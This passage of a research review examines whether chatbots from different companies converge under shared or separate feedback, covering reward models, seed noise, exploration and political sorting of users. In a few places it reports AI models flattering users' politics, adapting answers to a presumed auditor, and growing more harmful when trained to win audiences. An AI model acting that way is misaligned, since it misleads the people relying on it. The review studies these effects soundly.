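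The companies could avoid this by using a common reward model, but that model might not suit both assistants. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one assistant, the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, with PPO. Reward models from the same lineage, unless they were very weak, raised its average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. Reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse and often produced no improvement, even when they were among the most accurate at picking the right answer. A weaker KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Yet Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in post-training.

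A reward model trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also led to worse results. The experiment shows that a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still train a particular assistant badly, so two companies that adopted the same reward model might see quite different changes in their assistants. However, the experiment trained only one assistant, so it can't show whether two would converge under a shared reward model.

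### How much difference chance produces

Two copies of the same base model end up somewhat different if they train on the same data with different random seeds. The seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured the effect of random seeds by fine-tuning models on one instruction dataset with three seeds. The models' cognitive bias scores varied moderately between seeds, and slightly more than their scores on a test of general knowledge. Results averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fully fine-tuned model.

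*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training recipes on three base models, with three seeds for each. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, the model's score for agreement with Democratic positions typically had a standard deviation of 0.033 between seeds. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Reinforcement learning can make them more sensitive, because two runs may sample different answers to the same prompts and so receive different rewards.

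With a standard deviation of 0.033 between runs, two base models that have the same average score over many runs can look different if a researcher trains each one only once. The difference between their two results would have a standard deviation of about 0.047, so a gap of 0.05 would be unremarkable. Training each model three times and comparing the averages would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.027.

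Seed noise also affects what counts as convergence. If two runs from the same base model end up 0.05 apart, we can't expect runs from two different base models to end up closer than that. A practical test of convergence would compare the distance between runs from different base models with the distance between repeat runs from the same base model.

Only Lu and colleagues report enough repeated runs to compare the differences between branches with the variation between runs. The safety branch's 8.2-point advantage under DPO had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across three seeds, so chance in post-training is unlikely to explain it. The 3.0-point advantage of the branches that split later had a standard deviation of 4.5 points and could easily be noise. The runs repeated fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but not the training on the 500 million tokens that distinguished the branches. A second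 branch trained on differently filtered web text provides a partial check, since it had no advantage over the first.

Christian and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so others can reproduce their runs but can't tell how the results would change with a different seed. Their main finding is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the same difference appeared in ten public reward models and in the underlying language models. The threshold of about 100,000 pairs and the widening gap for Qwen are less certain. Murthy and colleagues' results partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, because Qwen and Llama differed in the same direction with both datasets and both algorithms. In Bhatia and colleagues' results, Llama moved further than Qwen on all 11 topics with the opposed pairs, but these aren't 11 independent tests because they all came from the same two training runs. For each combination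 of starting model and data, Malik and colleagues list the best reward model across several settings and seeds, which is useful for finding good training recipes but doesn't show how much the runs varied.

Pretraining also has seed noise, which takes far more compute to measure. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data, and 25 models that differed in their pretraining data. But the models in the first group had 410 million parameters and those in the second about a billion, and each dataset in the second group had only one seed. The spreads within the two groups therefore aren't directly comparable.

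None of the five experiments on shared training data repeated pretraining from scratch with new random seeds. A gap between Llama and Gemma could come from their pretraining text, their network designs or chance variation in a single pretraining run, and the experiments can't separate these causes. This makes it harder to explain why the products differ, but it matters little when comparing two particular products, because users only use the one version of each that the company released.

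## Feedback that covers only a model's own answers

When researchers train different models on the same records, they leave out an important feature of deployment, which is that users rate only the answers a model gave. Two companies can therefore serve the same people and still collect records with almost no answers in common. The argument for convergence assumes that feedback covers the behaviours on which the models differ, but those are the behaviours that separate records are most likely to miss.

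Suppose users approve 55% of short answers and 65% of long ones. Models A and B each estimate both rates and always give the kind of answer with the higher estimate. A starts with estimates of 60% for short answers and 50% for long ones, and B starts with the reverse. A gives short answers, and the ratings lower its estimate for them to 55%. This is still above its estimate for long answers, so A never gives a long answer, and that estimate stays 15 points too low. B gives long answers, its estimate for them rises to 65%, and it keeps giving them. The total variation distance between the two models is 1, and more ratings from the same users don't reduce it.

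The other obstacles to convergence are absent here. Neither model rules out any possibility, both interpret an approval the same way, and no penalty holds them near their starting points. Each predicts the ratings of its own answers almost perfectly. In Xu and colleagues' sycophancy example, a false assumption linking the two approval rates helped keep the models from converging. Model A makes no such assumption here and is wrong only because it lacks data.

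A chance run of disapprovals for short answers could lead A to try a long one. If each starting estimate carries the weight of 100 earlier ratings, there is about a 1.5% chance that A's estimate for short answers ever falls below 50%. With the weight of only 10 ratings, the chance is about 55%. Pooling the two companies' records is more reliable. Once A has seen 100 typical ratings of each kind of answer, its two estimates meet at 57.5%, and further ratings move it to long answers.

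### Why a learner may stop experimenting

A could also give a few long answers just to see how users react. Economists and statisticians study this choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler learns how well a machine pays only by playing it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, explain that such a seller should experiment, but that even the best policy may never fully reveal demand because experiments cost money.

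Easley and Kiefer (1988) generalized this result in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*. They showed that under broad conditions a learner's beliefs settle down, though not always on the truth, and that the best strategy leads to complete learning only in some problems. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), they found that there is always a nearly optimal strategy that lets the learner discover everything the data could reveal, while other nearly optimal strategies behave very differently in the long run. Two companies could therefore do almost equally well and still learn different things about their users.

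Once A has learned that users approve 55% of short answers, its estimates imply that giving 100 long ones would lose 5 approvals on average. But the trial might also show that long answers are better, which would raise the approval rate of A's later answers. The expected gain is only about 0.12 percentage points, so it would take roughly 4,000 further answers to make up for the lost approvals. A company with millions of users should clearly run the trial. But a chatbot gets many kinds of questions and could answer each in many ways, and a trial is much less worthwhile for a question that users ask a few hundred times a year.

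### Learning from a rival's results

Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, studied learners who repeatedly choose the action that looks best at the moment, see their own and their neighbours' choices and results, and update by Bayes' rule. Their priors may differ, but none rules out any possible state of the world. Bala and Goyal proved that if a chain of observation connects every learner to every other, all of them receive the same expected payoff in the long run. A learner that kept seeing a neighbour succeed 65% of the time wouldn't stay with an action that succeeds 55% of the time. So when the actions have different payoffs, all the learners end up choosing the same one.

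This supports pooling, at least between companies whose users want the same things. But the learners may all settle on the worse action. In one of Bala and Goyal's examples, a familiar action succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds more often, but the learners aren't sure that it does. In any finite group, everyone may be unlucky with the new action at first and give it up, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds.

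More observation can make this worse. Bala and Goyal imagine infinitely many learners in a line, each watching its two neighbours and a "Royal Family" of five whom everyone watches. Everyone starts out slightly in favour of a new action, which is in fact the better one, and tries it. If all five royals fail in the first round, their failures outweigh the few successes that any one learner can see, and the whole society permanently abandons the new action. With a true success rate of 60%, this happens about 1% of the time. Without the Royal Family, the society eventually finds the better action. A public preference dataset that every developer uses might similarly make models converge on whatever its first few thousand ratings happened to favour.

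Pooled records also contain only answers that at least one model gave. If users would approve a clarifying question 80% of the time but neither A nor B ever asks one, pooling makes both models converge on long answers and keep giving them.

### Priors that prevent any exploration

In the example, A's starting estimates were only mildly wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a worse prior can do. They study AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that chooses actions to maximize expected reward. AIXI gives every computable environment some probability, so the damage doesn't come from a failure of absolute continuity.

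Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". They pick any computable policy, such as always giving short answers, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent gives this punishing environment a probability of about 95% and spreads the other 5% over ordinary environments. As long as it follows the policy, it expects the same observations from the punishing environment as from the ordinary ones, so no observation changes these probabilities. The agent expects a reward of at most about 0.05 from departing, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from staying. Two such agents with different dogmatic priors could face the same world forever without becoming more alike.

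Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, and nobody has shown that a language model has one. There is also an exception for environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, as long as it plans further and further ahead. But caution can have a similar effect in practice. If a company never lets its assistant discuss medication doses because it fears a disaster, it gathers no evidence from its own product about whether that fear is justified.

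The problem shrinks if the agent explores regardless of how much value it expects from exploring, though Leike and Hutter warn that this can require actions the agent expects to bring extreme losses or danger. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a gentler remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Model A would then give long answers about 16% of the time, even after learning that users approve 55% of short ones, and would soon correct its estimate.

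### What coverage requires in preference training

In research on preference training, the corresponding idea is coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it with a ratio:

π(y given x) / μ(y given x) ≤ C

Here μ is the process that produced the answers in the records, and π is a model that training might produce. Global coverage means that the bound holds with a single finite number C for every possible π, prompt x and answer y. It fails if μ never produces some answer that π could give, and it means little if C is enormous.

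Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best model. Suppose a model can give a short answer, give a long answer or ask a clarifying question, but the records compare only short answers with long ones. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. A model that gives 30% long answers, 20% short answers and 50% clarifying questions therefore fits the records as well as one that gives 3%, 2% and 95%. Two companies could train on identical records, fit them equally well and still have models that behave very differently. In a real network, the probability of a clarifying question would depend on the starting weights and the similarities between answers.

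Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only local coverage, which means the bound has to hold only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Training samples answers from the current model, so if the model drifts towards asking clarifying questions, those questions appear in the samples and the penalty applies. Song and colleagues call this "online" because the model writes new answers during training, but a reward model fitted to the old records scores those answers, and no user sees them. They also tested a hybrid method, which is DPO with an added penalty computed on the model's own samples. On a summarization task, the hybrid beat DPO in GPT-4's judgments and stayed closer to the reference model.

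However, local coverage doesn't make two models alike. It helps each model reach the best solution near its own reference, and those solutions differ when the references do. A fixed dataset also provides no training signal for good answers it lacks, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that any fixed dataset is unlikely to cover enough for the most capable models.

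Collecting new feedback on the current model's answers can fill these gaps. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert. They trained it against a reward model that they regularly updated with the expert's comments on new stories. This achieved about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. In related tests with Qwen, they tried sending the expert the stories on which the reward model's grades varied most or differed most from the expert's. Neither method improved the updated reward model more than picking stories at random. Both methods could only select from stories the model had already written.

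Deliberate exploration changes which answers the model writes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes methods that add a bonus when fitting the reward model, so that uncertain answers score higher. In the example, A might score each kind of answer by its estimate plus two standard deviations. Long answers would then score 60%, compared with just over 55% for the well-tested short ones, so A would try them. If users disliked them, their score would fall and A would return to short answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) likewise describes a bonus meant to move probability towards answers that the model has rarely given, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its bonus on how much information past comparisons already provide about a pair of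 answers.

### Whether random sampling explores enough

One objection is that language models don't always give the answer they rate highest. They sample their answers, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable next token. A real model like A would occasionally give a long answer, users would rate it, and training could build on that rating.

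*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers the best theoretical support for this view. It proves that with a KL penalty, a learner's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if it always samples from the best model according to its current estimates, with no exploration bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal model's probability for any answer is at most exp(1/β) times the reference model's, where β is the strength of the penalty. An answer too rare to be tried is therefore fairly rare in the ideal model too, so missing it adds little to the shortfall.

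Even with this guarantee, two models can remain different, because each model's target depends on its own reference model. A weak enough penalty can bring the two targets together, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the shortfall is proportional to exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The algorithm also draws one answer in every pair from the reference model, so it keeps testing the answers that model gives often.

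How well sampling works in practice depends on how rare the untried answer is. Telling a 65% approval rate from a 55% one takes about 100 ratings. The table shows how many answers a model must give to collect 100 ratings, both when users rate every answer and when they rate only one in a thousand.

| Probability of a long answer | Answers needed, all rated | Answers needed, 0.1% rated |
|---|---|---|
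| 10% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.0001% | 100 million | 100 billion |

A popular chatbot could collect enough ratings on a general habit such as answer length within days, because every conversation is relevant. The objection is sound in such cases, and A would probably learn that users like long answers. The objection is much weaker for an unusual answer to an uncommon question. The probabilities can also fall during training, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, where reinforcement learning reduced the variety of correct solutions.

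Temperature has a large effect on these numbers. If one token decides between a short and a long answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns a 1% chance into about 0.01%. A temperature of 2 raises the 1% chance to about 9%, but it also makes every other word more random and can spoil the answer.

### Whether the candidate answers differ enough

Even frequent sampling won't help if the samples don't differ in ways that matter to users. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests: two that expressed opposite values, one that was balanced, and a default answer from a Llama model. The values came from two dimensions that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional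 to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same requests in English at temperature 1, and GPT-4o classified the answers. Nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, a region that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If each answer independently had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a pair of answers would include a traditional one about 8% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because answers can vary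 more in wording without varying more in values.

Asking one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" worked much better. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did by default.

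To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a user who always prefers one of the four values. They trained two Llama models on its choices, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time according to the same judge, so they had learned almost nothing about the preference. With negatively correlated samples, they won about 70–90% of the time. The judge's preferences were the same in both cases, and only the answers it chose between differed. The gains might be smaller with real users, who are less consistent than this judge.

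Ordinary samples from 21 models also failed, even though the models came from many developers. Pooling helps A and B because one gives the long answers that the other lacks, but it can't supply answers that all the models avoid. Poor coverage can therefore preserve a difference between models when companies keep separate records, but it can also keep models alike when they already share a habit, even if many users would prefer something else.

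Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. Companies that trained on this dataset would all be using the same feedback, which covers a wider range of values than their own models' usual answers do.

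## Users who choose among competing models

The two companies in the previous example served similar people. In practice, people choose which assistant to use, and if users with different tastes choose different assistants, the companies collect ratings that reflect those differences. The fifth premise of the argument for convergence, that the models receive the same feedback, then fails more seriously than when companies only keep separate records, because the ratings now come from different populations. This sorting can also reinforce itself, because each model learns to suit its current users, which gives them a reason to stay and people with other tastes a reason to go elsewhere.

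### How users and services sort each other

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses this loop mathematically. In its model, several groups divide their use among several services. A group can be a demographic group, a single person or a type of task, such as creative writing or homework. The risk Rᵢ(θ) is group i's average loss from a service with parameters θ. In each round, each group shifts its use towards the services that give it lower risk, then each service retrains to lower the average risk of its current users.

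Suppose two equally large groups of users differ in how blunt they like a chatbot to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gentle group's ideal is 0 and the blunt group's is 1, and each user's risk is the squared distance between the chatbot's bluntness and their ideal. Services A and B both start at 0.5, and each serves half of each group. No user has a reason to switch services, and neither service has a reason to change its bluntness.

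Now suppose chance gives A 55% of the gentle group and 45% of the blunt group. Retraining moves A to 0.45 and B to 0.55. The gentle group's risk is then 0.20 with A and 0.30 with B, so more of that group moves to A, and A becomes gentler. One of Dean and colleagues' standard update rules multiplies each group's share at each service by e^(−γ × risk) and rescales the shares. With γ = 1, A has 81% of the gentle group after five rounds and 99.7% after ten. The services end up at 0 and 1, the two groups' ideals.

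The general result assumes that each group's risk is a differentiable, convex function of the parameters, which rules out separate dips where retraining could get stuck. It also assumes that there are no more services than groups, and that each side can eventually reach its best option if the other side stays still. Under these assumptions, Dean and colleagues prove that, with one exception described below, asymptotically stable equilibria (those to which the system returns after a small disturbance) are segmented, meaning that each group uses only one service. Conversely, a segmented equilibrium is asymptotically stable if each service has a unique best setting for its users and every group strictly prefers its own service. This second condition requires the services to differ, since no group could strictly prefer one of two identical services.

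The proof is based on the total risk, averaged over all users. A group lowers it by moving to a better service, and a service lowers it by retraining, so the system can be stable only at a local minimum. Once the services have adapted to a given division of users, the total risk is a concave function of that division, so its minima are at the edges of its domain. In the example, if A has a share p of the gentle group and B has the same share of the blunt group, the total risk is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1.

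As an exception, a group can stay divided among several services if each is already ideal for it. Dean and colleagues call such an equilibrium balanced and point out that arbitrarily small changes in the groups' tastes can destroy it. But it covers the important case in which everyone wants the same thing. If both groups' ideal were 0.5, A and B would both settle at 0.5 however the users divided themselves. Similarly, two chatbots could come to differ in bluntness while both learn to do arithmetic correctly.

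The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because a neural network's loss isn't a convex function of its weights. Real users may also stay with a worse service out of habit. If 20% of each group never left each service, A and B would settle at 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. The difference would persist, although neither service would have a segmented audience.

### Party and the choice of chatbot

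In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for a self-reinforcing loop they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. People with different politics must choose different models, their feedback must push the models apart, and users must respond to the resulting differences.

For the first condition, the paper draws on a companion experiment by several of the same researchers. In it, 1,884 people in the United States judged the outputs of four AI systems and then chose one to use, with payment for accuracy. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, paid one. Participants returned to a model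 they had previously preferred 71% of the time.

These gaps imply fairly mild sorting. If two models divided equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans between them, a gap of 19.9 points would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40. Sorting seems to be stronger when the choice is openly political. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one 64.2% of conservatives. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the left-leaning bot's audience would be 71% liberal and the right-leaning bot's 85% conservative.

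People may be responding to a brand's reputation instead of the model's answers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of major models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions. Reputations can also change quickly. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later.

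If users sorted themselves by brand, companies would still get different feedback, but this might at first bring their models closer together. If Grok started to the left of its rivals and attracted Republicans anyway, their ratings would push it towards those rivals before pushing it past them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. It had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. This doesn't show that user feedback caused the change, since developers can also change a model's political answers deliberately.

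Most American chatbot users also have ChatGPT in common. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that 24% used Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. The shares for the seven listed chatbots add up to 116% of adults, so the average chatbot user uses more than two. Someone who uses several chatbots may rate answers from all of them, which keeps the companies' audiences more alike than an experiment in which each user chooses one model would suggest.

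### Training copies of one model for opposite audiences

To test the second condition, Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew surveys that records how members of each party answered. For each of 500 training questions, the model wrote eight possible answers. Each of 50 synthetic users preferred the answer most popular with their party and rejected the least popular one.

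The researchers compared the copies on 160 questions that neither had seen in training, and repeated the whole process five times for each of three models. The copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. In every run, the copy trained for the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. If the direction were random, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of it matching the feedback in all five runs for a given model.

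The effect could spread beyond the topics in the feedback. When the researchers removed a whole area, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions in that area, averaged over four areas. With a different prompt format, they disagreed on 33.7%. Mistral's answers moved in a consistent political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's answers varied with the topic and prompt. The samples were small, with only eight test questions on foreign policy.

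The size of the effect depends heavily on training settings. The main results used two passes through the data. With one pass and a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Other choices also made divergence easier to detect. The 90/10 audiences were much more lopsided than the 60/40 split implied by the companion experiment, and the researchers picked the questions on which the parties disagreed most. Synthetic Democrats also always agreed on the best option, which real Democrats often would not.

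The main experiment also had no pairs of copies trained separately for the same audience, so some of the 40.9% may be ordinary variation between training runs, although such variation can't explain the consistent political direction. Because the copies started out identical, the experiment shows that different audiences can make identical models diverge, but not what happens to models with different pretraining. Their initial differences might reinforce or counteract the effect of their audiences.

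### Pooling feedback across audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested pooling with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced a growing share of each copy's users with users drawn from the whole surveyed population.

| Share of users drawn from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the two copies received different random samples of users from the same population, so 3.8% is a rough estimate of the difference due to chance in this model. Full pooling is the closest the study comes to a same-audience control, and it suggests that the audiences caused most of the 31.9% difference.

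Each condition was run only once, but the fall is too large to be explained by chance alone. Chance alone could explain some of the results of a companion test, in which raising the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50 raised the difference from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The 20-user condition differed from the unpooled condition in the table only in its random seed, yet their results were five points apart. The increase from 20 to 50 users was only slightly larger than that. The additional users also expressed the same party preferences as before, so they mainly gave the model more training on the same evidence.

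One company can easily pool feedback from its own products, but rivals have reasons not to pool theirs with each other. Törnberg and colleagues point out that companies want to protect their data, distinguish their products and please their existing users. They suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits, which wouldn't require companies to exchange raw user data. Someone would also have to decide which groups the pooled feedback should represent and how to weigh their disagreements. Simply combining all records would give the most influence to whichever company's users leave the most ratings.

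### When small differences grow

No experiment has yet run the whole loop, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user i has a fixed political position xᵢ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), though real users' views may change as they use a model. Model m has a position zₘ on the same scale, and all four models start near zero. In each round, the probability that user i chooses model m is proportional to

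exp(−α × |xᵢ − zₘ| + ρ × [1 if the user chose m last time, otherwise 0])

The constant α sets how much users care about political fit, and ρ how strongly they tend to return to the same model. Each model then updates:

new zₘ = zₘ + η × (f̄ₘ − zₘ) − λ × zₘ

Here f̄ₘ is the average feedback from the model's current users, each of whom reports their position with random noise. The constant η sets how quickly the model moves towards this average, and λ sets how strongly regularization pulls it back towards the centre. The main simulation used α = 4, η = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.

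With these settings, the models' small initial differences grew and their audiences separated. The models largely kept their initial order, with a correlation of 0.974 between starting and final positions. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models but left users' choices unchanged, the differences largely disappeared. The models move apart on different evidence, so this isn't polarization in the strict sense.

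Törnberg and colleagues located the boundary between growth and decline by running the simulation with many settings. The following approximation, which is not taken from their paper, gives a simple formula for it when the differences are small. Suppose model m is slightly to the right of the average model, by a distance δ, and ρ = 0. A user on the right is closer to m by δ than to the average model, so their probability of choosing m is higher by a fraction of about αδ. For a user on the left, it is lower by the same fraction. If the population is balanced around zero, the average position of m's audience is therefore about α × E|x| × δ, where E|x| is the users' average distance from the centre. Putting this into the update rule gives

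new δ ≈ δ × [1 + η × (α × E|x| − 1) − λ]

so the difference grows when

α × E|x| > 1 + λ/η

The users in the simulation come from two normal distributions centred on −0.4 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes E|x| about 0.41. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, differences grow when α is above about 2.9. At α = 4 they initially grow by about 2% per round. In one test the researchers raised λ to 0.05, which raises the threshold to about 4.9, so differences shrink at α = 4. The number of models doesn't affect the threshold.

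Whether real users are above the threshold is hard to tell. The companion experiment measured gaps in choices, which could reflect strong reactions to small political differences or weak reactions to large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated α under two assumptions about d, which is half the difference between a user's perceived political distances from two models:

| Partisan gap in choices | α if d = 0.10 | α if d = 0.05 |
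|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only the highest of these values exceeds the threshold of 2.9, and it is close to the value used in the main simulation. The other three wouldn't produce growth even with no regularization, because the threshold would still be about 2.4. Slower learning makes growth harder by raising the threshold, which is about 3.8 for the gentler fine-tuning runs (η of about 0.018) if λ stays at 0.01.

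Habit has the opposite effect. When users tend to return to the same model, a small preference has a larger cumulative influence on who uses it. Extending the approximation to the 71% repeat rate from the companion experiment lowers the threshold from 2.9 to about 1.8, below three of the four values in the table. But Törnberg and colleagues caution that people may return to a model because they like its politics or its quality. α may therefore already include some of the apparent habit.

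The approximation also gives a rough estimate of how much feedback companies would need to pool to stop differences between models from growing. If each model took a fraction κ of its feedback from the whole population, α × E|x| would be multiplied by 1 − κ. At the main simulation's settings, companies would need to pool about 27% of their feedback.

Models can also stay different without this growth. If brand loyalty alone fixed two audiences at 60/40 and 40/60, their average positions would be −0.08 and 0.08, and the models would settle at about −0.07 and 0.07, however little users noticed the difference. In Dean and colleagues' example, by contrast, any initial imbalance grows because users keep moving as long as one service suits them better, and nothing pulls the services back to the centre.

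The third condition, that users respond to differences created by feedback, remains untested. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blinded experiment in which people choose between the copies trained for Democratic and Republican audiences.

### Whether separation serves users

Dean and colleagues define social welfare so that it rises as total risk falls. By this measure, the sorting of users and services never lowers overall welfare. In the bluntness example, if both services had to train on pooled feedback, they would stay at 0.5 and every user would have a risk of 0.25. After segmentation, every user's risk is zero. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) study classifiers that compete for users. They propose a training method that maximizes a provider's market share, and find that it benefits consumers as well as providers and that the market quickly reaches equilibrium.

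The result can be far from the best one even by Dean and colleagues' measure, total risk. Suppose three groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of users, with ideals at 0, 1 and 2.8. If service A has only the first group, it settles at 0, and service B settles at 1.6 to serve the other two. No group wants to switch, and the total risk is 0.43. If A instead served the first two groups at 0.5 and B served the third at 2.8, the total would be 0.20. Users wouldn't reach this arrangement by choice, because the second group is better off with B at 1.6 than with A at 0. Dean and colleagues also simulated a market in which services repeatedly split in two. Total risk fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off.

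Törnberg and colleagues worry about a harm that this measure leaves out. People who rely on different models for political information may lose a shared basis for political knowledge, even if each person is satisfied with the answers. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that segregation can be harmful and that whether it is desirable depends on the application.

Much of the disagreement depends on what users' reactions measure. For matters of taste, such as bluntness, lower risk is a real benefit, and there is little reason to give everyone the same answer. For factual questions, if users rated answers by accuracy, every group would have the same ideal and the services could converge on it. If users instead reward answers that suit their politics, segmentation lowers measured risk by giving each group the errors it likes. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives some reason to expect that what users approve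 of will differ from what benefits them. In its simulations of sales, elections and social media, training language models to win over audiences improved their performance but also increased harmful behaviour.

### One model that answers users differently

A company could also keep a mixed audience by adapting its answers to each user. In Dean and colleagues' model, a service that could tell the two groups apart and answer each as bluntly as it prefers would have no reason to specialize, and neither group would have a reason to leave. This is another case of the balanced exception, because the same flexible service is ideal for everyone.

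Personalizing a single model may satisfy users about as well as offering a choice of models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' tastes from votes on Arena, a public site that compares models. When the researchers told one model what a user liked, its answers won 68% of the time, about as often as when they routed prompts among ten models. The comparison depends on how users value links in answers and assumes that a user's tastes stay the same across prompts.

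Models differ in how readily they learn to personalize. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every prompt. Changing the stated party changed Mistral's answers to about 19–24% of unseen questions, but Qwen's to only 3–4%. In the earlier experiment, Qwen had separated most under different audiences and Mistral least. These results only hint that a model's ability to adapt to individuals reduces how much it shifts as a whole, because each model was run only once.

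Deployed chatbots already personalize political answers slightly. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five US states, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each user's account received the same questions twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' partisan slant without knowing which had used memory. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

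Personalization also makes convergence harder to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard political questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person it infers is asking. Two models might therefore give similar answers to a researcher but differ in how they answer a Republican user. A fairer comparison would give both models the same information about a user and measure how far apart their answers are.

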